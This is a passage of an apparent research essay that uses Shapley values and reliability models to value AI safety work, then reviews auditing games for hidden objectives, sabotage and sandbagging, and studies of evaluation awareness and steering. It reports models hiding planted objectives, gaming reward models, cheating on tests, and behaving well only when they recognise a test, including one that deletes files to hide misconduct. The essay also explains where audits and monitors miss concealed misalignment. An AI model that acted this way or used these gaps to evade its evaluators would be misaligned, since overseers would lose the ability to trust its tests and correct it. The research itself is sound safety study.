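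The same thing happens in the three-safeguard example. If two teams share the procedure project and it fails without either one, the procedure's share rises from 26 to 30 percent and the tool's falls from 32 to 25 percent, so their ranking reverses. If one team runs both the tool and procedure projects, their combined share rises from 58 to 62.5 percent. Sempere (2020) says in *Shapley Values II* that Shapley values reward agents for splitting up, but the second case shows that they can also reward merging.

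Leaving a player out of the calculation can reverse which option has the higher Shapley value. Sempere discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which four people must stand on a platform to save 100 miners. One of the four could leave and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would then step in, so leaving saves more lives. With Sempere's inputs, that person's Shapley value is 28 for leaving and 26 for staying. If the analyst forgets the fifth person, the values are 10 for leaving and 32.5 for staying.

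In the second post, Sempere also concedes that Shapley values ignore effort and intentions. Someone who only tells a volunteer about a project gets as much credit as someone who also does half the work, as long as the project needed both people. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms, so any rule that fixes this must break at least one of them. Sempere suggests choosing a measure to suit its purpose, and lists coordination, awards, punishment, incentives and the division of spoils as separate purposes.

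### Decisions already made

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Shapley values can mislead when others have already acted. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 toward the large project. Alice can either complete it and add 15 units of good, or fund a small project and add 10. A simple comparison of Shapley values, 7.5 against 10, favors the small project, even though choosing it does 5 units less good. Ord proposed treating settled decisions as part of the environment and dividing credit only among people whose decisions are still "live". Alice would then be the only player, and her Shapley value would equal her counterfactual impact.

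Sempere replied that this rule can be manipulated. A donor who expects others to follow it can commit early to a favorite charity and draw their money to it. Sempere traces the disagreement to decision theory, specifically to whether an agent should count only the people it can still causally affect. For funders, much depends on whether they will deal with each other again, because a funder can't change a grant it has already made but can adjust next year's grants in response to what others do.

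### Guidance at the margin

Sempere also gave an informal proof that donors who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good, but the three-safeguard example is a counterexample. Suppose two funders can each pay for one project, all the projects cost the same, and paying for the same project twice adds nothing. The table shows the Shapley value a funder would get from each choice.

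| Other funder's choice | Tool | Procedure | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.0035 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| Procedure | 0.0193 | 0.0018 | 0.0236 |
| Monitor | 0.0053 | 0.0026 | 0.0123 |

The monitor earns the most credit in every row, so both funders would pay for it and cut risk by only 0.0245, while the best pair, the tool and the procedure, would cut it by 0.035. Counterfactual reasoning leads them to that pair. If the funders take turns choosing whatever adds most to the other's project, they end up with the tool and the procedure wherever they start. When funders share a goal, the best combination is always stable under counterfactual reasoning, because no funder can improve the total by switching alone. Worse combinations may also be stable, as Alice and Bob's was, and the funders would have to talk to each other to escape one.

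Funders who do talk to each other can compare whole combinations of projects without first dividing the credit. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, consider efforts whose benefits arrive all at once, such as campaigns against a harmful custom that persists until enough people abandon it. Past returns per dollar are a poor guide to such efforts because they may be close to zero until the tipping point. They think the Shapley value would handle these cases in principle, but calculating it requires knowing what every possible coalition would achieve, and nobody knows this for social change. A research planner who did know what every set of projects would achieve could pick the best set within the budget without calculating Shapley values.

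## What interpretability tools add to alignment audits

Researchers have begun to measure what one pair of research directions, interpretability tools and alignment audits, achieves in different combinations. They use auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it. The first team knows the flaw, so it can score every attempt.

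### The links in an audit

An interpretability tool reduces risk only through a chain of events:

1. The auditors get access to what they need, such as the model's internal activity or its training data.
2. A tool reveals something relevant.
3. An investigator notices it and follows it up.
4. The investigator reaches the correct conclusion.
5. Somebody with authority acts on it, for example by delaying the model's release.

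If any link fails, the audit prevents nothing, so improvements to different links are complements. In the three-safeguard example, which assumes access, the tool represents the second link and the procedure represents all the later ones.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 forum post, describes an early version of the auditing game. One researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. This tests whether the tools are enough for an audit on their own. Planners need to know what the tools add when auditors can also question the model, and this version of the game can't show that.

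### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. The habits all served one objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, the AI systems that rate a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases.

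*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team trained the hidden objective into the model. The team first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases, then on answers written under special instructions, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. They left five biases out of the training that followed the documents, to test whether the model had learned a general aim or just a list of habits. One of the 52 biases was a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behavior, which gave the model a reason to hide its objective.

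Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. Data access also helped the interpretability tools. The main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. The version in the original audit was trained on the same synthetic documents that gave the model its objective.

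Prompting alone could also reveal information about the biases. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 percent of the samples contained such information, compared with 1.2 percent when they had it write the user's next message. In the replication with the open model Llama 3.3 70B, both methods failed almost completely. A standard sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents still had a feature that activated when the model exploited a bias. But the feature also activates for chemistry and technology, and nobody tested whether auditors would have understood it.

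### Automated investigators

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can change one thing and compare success rates. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the hidden-objective game in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.

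The tools stayed the same, so the gain came from the procedure. Some of it may come from repetition alone, because four independent attempts, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would include at least one success 43 percent of the time. Anthropic also reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning, which suggests that they complement each other. However, the developers built the agent using this same game, so its success rates may not carry over to other models.

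Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a version of the game played without the training data. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes part of a model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both train until the reconstruction is accurate. Agents with a natural language autoencoder won between 12 and 15 percent of the time. Agents without one won less than 3 percent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools, though none of those tools had been trained on the target's data.

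This is the clearest evidence that an interpretability tool can add something to an audit, although the new tool still failed at least 85 percent of the time and was tested on a single artificial target. It also changes the interpretation of the original game. Anthropic says the older tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behavior back to the training data, and without that data they achieved almost nothing.

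### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

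| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and an unusual way of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Prefilling writes the start of the model's answer for it, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text. These black-box tools need no access to the model's internals. By themselves, they added nothing. Success rose by 16 to 22 points with the scaffolded versions, in which a second AI wrote many varied inputs for the tool and gave all the results to the agent.

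White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, gave mixed results. With the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Honesty steering, which adds to the model's activity a pattern linked to honest answers, was the worst of the tools because it often produced false admissions of misalignment.

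A tool could reveal good evidence and still not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, by asking an AI judge whether the output contained enough to identify the behavior. Several tools did well on that test and badly in the agent's hands, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it:

- Agents underuse tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.
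- Noisy output distracts them. Agents that read summaries from Petri, an automated tester, questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat.
- They can't turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing code that merely passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agents went on asking general questions about coding and puzzles.

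In these cases, the second link in the chain worked and the third or fourth failed. The investigator model was small even by the standards of the time, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Today's best agents are much stronger, so the size of the gap measured in AuditBench is probably out of date.

### Comparisons with a stronger baseline

A tool can also appear to help only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given its price and color. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then had to predict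 the rest.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching, the best white-box tool, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. It scored 3.3 points higher than the better behavioral method when the models had learned no explanation and 3.7 points higher when the explanation was false, but 2.4 points lower when the explanation was truthful. Sparse autoencoders and most other white-box tools scored within about two points of the agent that had no extra information.

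Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Suppose Y is the model's decision on a new input, W is the tool's output, and I is the information that W gives about Y beyond the new input, the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. For an ideal predictor,

0 ≤ gain in accuracy from the tool ≤ √(I / 2)

If I is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If behavior already reveals everything the tool does, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. An ideal investigator never does worse with more information, so when a tool lowers an agent's success, as in AuditBench, the cause is how the agent uses it.

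The most discouraging result concerns flaws that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary conversations for surprising behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma gave a wrong description of what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

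They then asked another AI to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use an interpretability tool: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three predictor families. Better instructions and a night of automated attempts to improve how the predictors used the tools didn't help either. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behavior, but the natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

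In a post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviors were simple mistakes. A model that is deceiving its graders may represent the deception more clearly, and the conversation may reveal less. They don't think the null result is a reason to abandon the tools, but they advise treating causal claims based on them as suggestive at most.

Studies that plant flaws in models have their own weakness, because the training can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules by a gentler method. The originals had kept only 86 percent of the base model's conversation score. The models that recovered most in general ability also became easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Pando's poor result for that tool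 may therefore be partly due to damage in the test models. But planted flaws can also be unrealistically easy to find, since narrow training tends to leave obvious traces in a model's activity.

### Guilty and innocent models

In most of these games every model has a hidden problem, so an auditor is never penalized for always suspecting one. A real audit also has to clear harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed models that concealed their abilities with harmless ones that had distracting quirks, and the auditors could not reliably tell them apart. Probes of the models' internal activity gave better leads than transcripts did, but the quirks set off false alarms and the auditors found the probe readings hard to trust.

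*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Of the five models tested, three would sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it, and the other two were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher with two hours to judge the models then classified all five correctly.

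The agent's own report and scores had singled out only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. Catching them required an investigator to read the worst transcripts. If the harmless models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released ones, the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

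This audit used no interpretability, which shows that behavioral methods can be enough when a model doesn't hide. It also came closer than the other games to the last step, acting on the findings, because the auditor made a recommendation: "Would try hard to block broad deployment." Nobody has tested whether a company would follow such advice with a commercial release at stake.

Interpretability has contributed to audits of real models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had inferred the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the questions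 into English but not the answers. The tool and the training data seem to have been complements here, since the team learned from the descriptions what to look for in the data and found the cause there.

The case has no comparison group, though, so an auditor who read only the transcripts might have had the same idea. Karvonen and colleagues say that most interpretability case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, lack this comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions can include false details, so they checked their conclusions by other methods.

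### A two-by-two test

To find out whether a tool and a procedure are complements, an experimenter needs success rates for four kinds of audit: with neither, with only the tool, with only the procedure, and with both. The calculation is the one for joint importance, with success rates S in place of risks and a 1 if the audit has the tool (first position) or the procedure (second):

interaction = S(1,1) − S(1,0) − S(0,1) + S(0,0)

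As in a reliability model, a positive interaction means the two projects are complements. In the three-safeguard example, the audit succeeds 2 percent of the time now, 16 percent after the tool project, 9 percent after the procedure project and 72 percent after both. The interaction is 0.72 − 0.16 − 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.49. Multiplying it by the probabilities of a misaligned model and a failed monitor, 0.1 and 0.5, gives 0.0245. This is how much more doing both projects reduces risk than the sum of their separate reductions.

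The hard part is defining "only the procedure." For a procedure built around an interpretability tool, it could mean that auditors form and test hypotheses on the same schedule, but use excerpts from the model's conversations instead of the tool's output.

AuditBench comes closest to measuring the interaction, with three of the four success rates needed. For text completion, agents succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with neither the tool nor varied prompts, about 35 percent with the tool alone, and 58 percent with both. The missing rate is for ordinary chat with many varied prompts written by a second AI. The interaction is 58.5 percent minus that rate. It would be 23 points if varied prompts did not improve ordinary chat's success rate, and close to zero if they raised it to 58 percent. Agents given summaries from Petri, which also generates many conversations automatically, succeeded 30.9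 percent of the time. This suggests a large interaction, but Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and were a poor fit for these targets.

Even a complete version of this comparison would concern a black-box tool. The other studies leave larger gaps.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What a two-by-two test still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Access to internals and data, together | Target | Separate changes to each |
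| Anthropic, auditing agents | One agent or many | Target and tools | Both versions without interpretability |
| Anthropic, language autoencoders | Tool | Target, no training data | A procedure built for the tool, with and without it |
| Zhong and colleagues | Tool, type of self-explanation | Investigator | The tool together with a truthful explanation |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Human review | Transcripts | A human without the agent |
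| Karvonen and colleagues | Tool, predictor, instructions | Conversations | Behaviors that the model conceals |

Human teams can't fill these gaps, because measuring an interaction takes many audits. With n independent audits of each kind and success rates near 50 percent, the interaction's standard error is about 1/√n. A hundred audits of each kind would give a standard error of 10 percentage points, so even a 20-point interaction would be barely detectable. Matching the precision of a simple comparison of two rates takes twice as many audits of each kind. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, which is more than enough to detect a 23-point interaction, even though repeated runs on the same target tend to give similar results.

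### Whether behavioral methods do most of the work

A skeptic can explain most of these results without giving interpretability much credit. The best tools in AuditBench were behavioral, and a careful reader caught the saboteurs. In the hidden-objective game, the older interpretability tools depended on the training data, and auditors with that data may be able to find the objective by searching it directly. On this view, interpretability is a resource-intensive substitute for good prompting and data access.

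The skeptic could be right about that, and tools and procedures could still be complements. Suppose an audit can detect misalignment through either the model's behavior or its internals. The two methods are substitutes, but the internal one still requires both a working tool and a sound procedure. In the three-safeguard example, those two projects together cut risk by 0.035. If behavioral methods already caught half of all misaligned models, and the two methods failed independently, the projects would still be complements but would cut risk by half as much, 0.0175.

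It is doubtful that the behavioral and internal routes miss misaligned models independently. With behavioral methods that catch half of the misaligned models, the two projects could cut risk by as little as 0.011 if both routes tend to miss the same models, or by as much as 0.024 if the internal route catches the ones that behavioral methods miss. The case for interpretability usually assumes a figure near the higher one, because a model that has learned to hide misalignment in its behavior may still show signs of it in its internals.

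The evidence that interpretability tools improve alignment audits is mixed. Agents with language autoencoders found a motive that agents without them almost never found, and relevance patching helped most when the models' explanations were missing or false. In AuditBench, however, white-box tools did worst on the models with the strongest concealment training, where they were most needed. A sparse autoencoder raised detection of one target's bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the scaffolded black-box tools each reached 15.

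A tool's average success rate doesn't show how much it adds to an audit, because catching a model that prompting would have caught anyway counts the same as catching one that nothing else finds. A planner needs to know how often the tool succeeds on the targets that the best behavioral auditors miss. Sheshadri and colleagues published each tool's results on every AuditBench target, so anyone could calculate this rate for those 56 models without running another audit.

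## How interpretability can make behavioral evaluations informative

Developers decide whether to release a model largely based on behavioral evaluations, which put the model in a scenario and record what it does. Good behavior in an evaluation is evidence about deployment only if the model would act the same way there. Many models now recognize when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and a misaligned model could use that knowledge to behave well during the test. Interpretability might help by exposing or suppressing this recognition, so that an ordinary behavioral test can find the misalignment.

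### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is misaligned after a clean result:

P(misaligned | clean) = m(1 − D) / [m(1 − D) + (1 − m)(1 − F)]

Here m is the probability before the test, D is the chance that the test catches a misaligned model, and F is the chance that it wrongly flags an aligned one. Let m be 0.1, as in the three-safeguard example, and F be zero. Suppose each scenario exposes a misaligned model 5 percent of the time if the model doesn't know it is a test. Suppose also that with probability a, a misaligned model recognizes the whole set of tests and hides its fault throughout. With n independent scenarios,

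D = (1 − a)(1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Chance that a misaligned model recognizes the tests and hides (a) | Probability of misalignment after 10 clean scenarios | After 50 | After any larger number, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0% |

Seeing no misbehavior in 50 scenarios lowers the probability of misalignment from 10 percent to below 1 percent if the model can't hide misalignment, but leaves it at 10 percent if the model always hides it.

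More scenarios and a method for handling awareness are therefore complements. With ten scenarios and a at 0.9, the tests catch 4 percent of misaligned models. Adding 40 scenarios raises this by 5 percentage points, and lowering a to 0.2 raises it by 28 points. Doing both raises it by 70 points, more than the sum of the separate gains, because D is a product of two factors, like the reliability of a series system.

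This result depends on the model recognizing all of the tests or none. If it instead had an independent 90 percent chance of recognizing each scenario, about 50 of 500 scenarios would go unrecognized, and the full set would catch about as many misaligned models as 50 scenarios that the model never recognized. Once a test set is large enough to expose a misaligned model about once on average, adding scenarios becomes a substitute for reducing the model's awareness of being tested.

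### How often models recognize tests

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognizing an evaluation, verbalizing that recognition, and acting on it. A clean result becomes less informative only when the model acts on the recognition, but most measurements count verbalizations.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model refused or voiced suspicion in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated auditor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Sonnet 4.5 made unprompted remarks about being in an evaluation 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Yet Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models when the institute asked them to tell evaluations from deployment, so it seems to have become more likely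 to mention tests without becoming better at recognizing them.

A model's awareness of being tested can grow without anyone training for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) at OpenAI studied a stage of o3's training meant only to improve its capabilities. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

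A fall in spoken awareness is harder to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, the share of samples with reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9 percent at the end of that stage to 2.7 percent in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped stating its reasoning about the test. The same doubt applies to a more recent result from Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. Forkast reported that Apollo found spoken awareness in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5.

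Researchers can use white-box methods to look for awareness that a model doesn't mention. For its recent models, Anthropic gives an investigator interpretability tools, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of audit transcripts met this standard for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. This measure is closer to the quantity required for the Bayes calculation than a count of remarks about being tested, but a judge's reading of internal activity doesn't prove that awareness caused the choice or show whether the model would otherwise have behaved worse.

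Rankings of models by awareness also depend on how awareness is measured. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that which model generated the deployment transcripts accounted for 11 percent of the variance in measured awareness and could change the ranking. Prompts that elicited one model's awareness well sometimes did no better than chance on another.

### Suppressing the recognition

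Researchers can find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior by suppressing that awareness and repeating the test. They use activation steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen pattern in the model's internal activity. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic chose 14 patterns that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four came from pairs of prompts that differed in, for example, whether they called a scenario fictional or real. Subtracting such a pattern is meant to make the model treat the scenario as real.

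| Test set | Spoken awareness before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the pattern | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

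In one scenario from the first set, the unsteered model refused to delete files that would expose its misconduct, and never mentioned a test. With one of the patterns suppressed, the model deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal.

Zero failures in 100 independent scenarios would ordinarily put the failure rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the suppressed model is a better guide to deployment, that bound was too low. But the highest rate comes from the most effective of 14 patterns, and most of the others produced rates of 5 percent or less.

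Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was strategically deceiving its testers. Recognizing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Even then, a clean result would overstate how well the model behaves outside tests, so the Bayes calculation applies whether or not the model is deceiving its testers.

The variation between test sets also matters for planning evaluations. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in every research sabotage scenario but in only a tenth of the financial crime scenarios. More research sabotage scenarios might therefore achieve little without suppression, but other kinds of scenarios could elicit behavior that the model doesn't associate with a test.

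Later results for Anthropic's models follow a similar pattern. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a commentary on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness increased misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression also increased cooperation with misuse but had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview behaved better than unsteered Opus 4.6.

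For Mythos 5.2, released in November, cheema argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behavior. Readers therefore have less information than before about how awareness affects the test results, even though the measured rate of awareness is higher.

Work outside Anthropic has produced mixed results too. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced that behavior. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed evaluation awareness in two models and found no increase in self-preservation bias in either.

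In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest awareness rate in the sample, 42.6 percent, and a low self-preservation score, 12.7 percent. The researchers could not steer the model because they had no access to its internals, so they could not tell whether the low score reflected good behavior or a response to the test.

### What suppression might get wrong

Steering can change more than awareness. If it makes aligned models misbehave, F is no longer zero, and a failed test becomes hard to interpret. Suppose a set of tests catches 74 percent of misaligned models and m is still 0.1. If steering causes 1 percent of aligned models to fail, 89 percent of the models that fail are misaligned, but if it causes 10 percent to fail, only 45 percent are.

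Anthropic tested whether general damage caused the failures by subtracting ten random features of the same strength. This produced no misaligned actions in the 100 invented scenarios, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But a pattern for awareness could still also carry information about ethics. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In the open model GPT-OSS-20b, steering with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming.

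Suppression can also fail to remove the model's awareness of being tested, and then a second clean result is no more informative than the first. If the model mentions the test less often, that isn't enough to show that suppression worked, because the suppressed pattern might control only whether the model mentions the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) builds a model that outputs a neutral symbol when it recognizes a test but never says so in words. Researchers can then use the symbol as a known label to compare with the internal evidence.

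Models trained to behave differently in evaluations, such as those *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes, allow a stronger check. The experimenter already knows how such a model acts when it believes it is deployed, and can test whether suppressing its evaluation awareness brings out that behavior. Success on a model trained this way wouldn't guarantee success on one whose awareness developed during ordinary training, but failure would be a clear reason to doubt the method.

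Evaluation awareness doesn't always make models look safer than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they tested made worse decisions in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct objective improved its results, and telling it an incorrect one worsened them. In these tests, removing a mistaken guess about the objective could therefore make a model look better.

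In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the prompt telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, and the model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same change lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The sentence hinted at the objective as well as the existence of a test, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment. Because such measurements are expensive, peralice tested only this sentence, the most informative of the prompt changes from an earlier post.

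Such a difference would greatly change how much testers can learn from a clean record. If runs are independent, a model that cheats 34 percent of the time has a 1.6 percent chance of producing ten clean runs, while a model that cheats 7 percent of the time has a 48 percent chance. The experiment also shows that testers can sometimes use an ordinary prompt to measure sensitivity to a test, without interpretability.

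### More realistic tests as a substitute

Testers could also make evaluations harder to distinguish from deployment. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to compare this method with traditional tests. Traditional alignment evaluations triggered signs of evaluation awareness 100 to 1,000 times as often as real traffic. In the simulations, all three measured rates were within 2.6 times those in real traffic.

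Realism and suppression are substitutes to the extent that they solve the same problem. Suppose either one alone would lower a from 0.9 to 0.2, and both together to about 0.04. With 50 scenarios, adopting one method would raise detection from 9 to 74 percent, and adding the other would raise it only to 88 percent. More scenarios would still complement either method.

A test doesn't have to remove every sign that the model is aware of being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If a real task would make the model equally suspicious, its behavior in the test is still representative, and suppressing that suspicion could make the test less accurate.

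Realism can change results in ways that steering doesn't. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. The tests may therefore have caused some of the earlier sabotage. But because the testers also reduced the nudges, the drop can't be attributed to realism alone.

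In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes another possible substitute, filtering details of evaluations and oversight out of training data. The argument for it is still mostly conceptual. Even if filtering worked, a capable model might recognize a test from an implausible scenario.

Deployment simulation reduces the need for interpretability most where developers have plenty of real conversations to reuse. For rare, high-stakes situations, such as an opportunity to disable a monitor, developers have few or no real conversations, so they must invent the scenario and may need to suppress the model's awareness of being tested to learn much from it. Interpretability can also complement realistic tests by checking whether the model recognizes the test without saying so.

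The steering comparisons suggest that awareness explains some of recent models' good test behavior, especially their refusals to help with misuse, but not most of their improvement over earlier models. They don't show how many misaligned models evaluators would catch by suppressing awareness, because nobody knew whether the models tested were misaligned. To measure that, researchers could use models trained to misbehave only when they appear to be deployed, and extend the two-by-two test to compare small and large sets of scenarios with and without suppression. Repeating the comparison with realistic scenarios would show how much suppression adds when the scenarios are already realistic.

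## Why enabling and foundational research is misvalued

In these experiments, interpretability helped prevent harm only by changing what an audit could find or how much a clean test result was worth. That makes it enabling research, which lowers risk mainly by making other research or safeguards effective. Foundational research is often further removed from reducing risk. It aims at general understanding, such as how neural networks represent concepts, and the people doing it may not know who will use the results. Ranking research directions one at a time can misvalue enabling and foundational work because the work it complements is missing, because it has several uses, or because it is too far from any safeguard.

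### Missing partners

Suppose that the three-safeguard example has no working tool or sound procedure yet, so the tool and the procedure are both certain to fail and R is 0.05. If only the tool's failure probability falls to 0.2, or only the procedure's falls to 0.1, R stays at 0.05 because the audit still fails every time. If both fall, R drops to 0.014, a cut of 0.036.

A planner who scored the projects separately would reject them both. Fussell-Vesely and Birnbaum importance are also zero for both events, so neither measure would reveal the mistake. Joint importance would, because it is still −0.05, the same as when the tool and the procedure sometimes worked. This mistake is especially likely in new research fields, where all the parts may be immature at once.

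### Several uses

An advance in interpretability might improve the auditors' tool and give the monitor better signals, lowering the monitor's failure probability from 0.5 to 0.4. R would then fall to 0.1 × 0.84 × 0.4 = 0.0336, a cut of 0.0154. An analyst who classified the advance as audit research and counted only its effect on audits would credit it with a cut of 0.007, less than half of its value.

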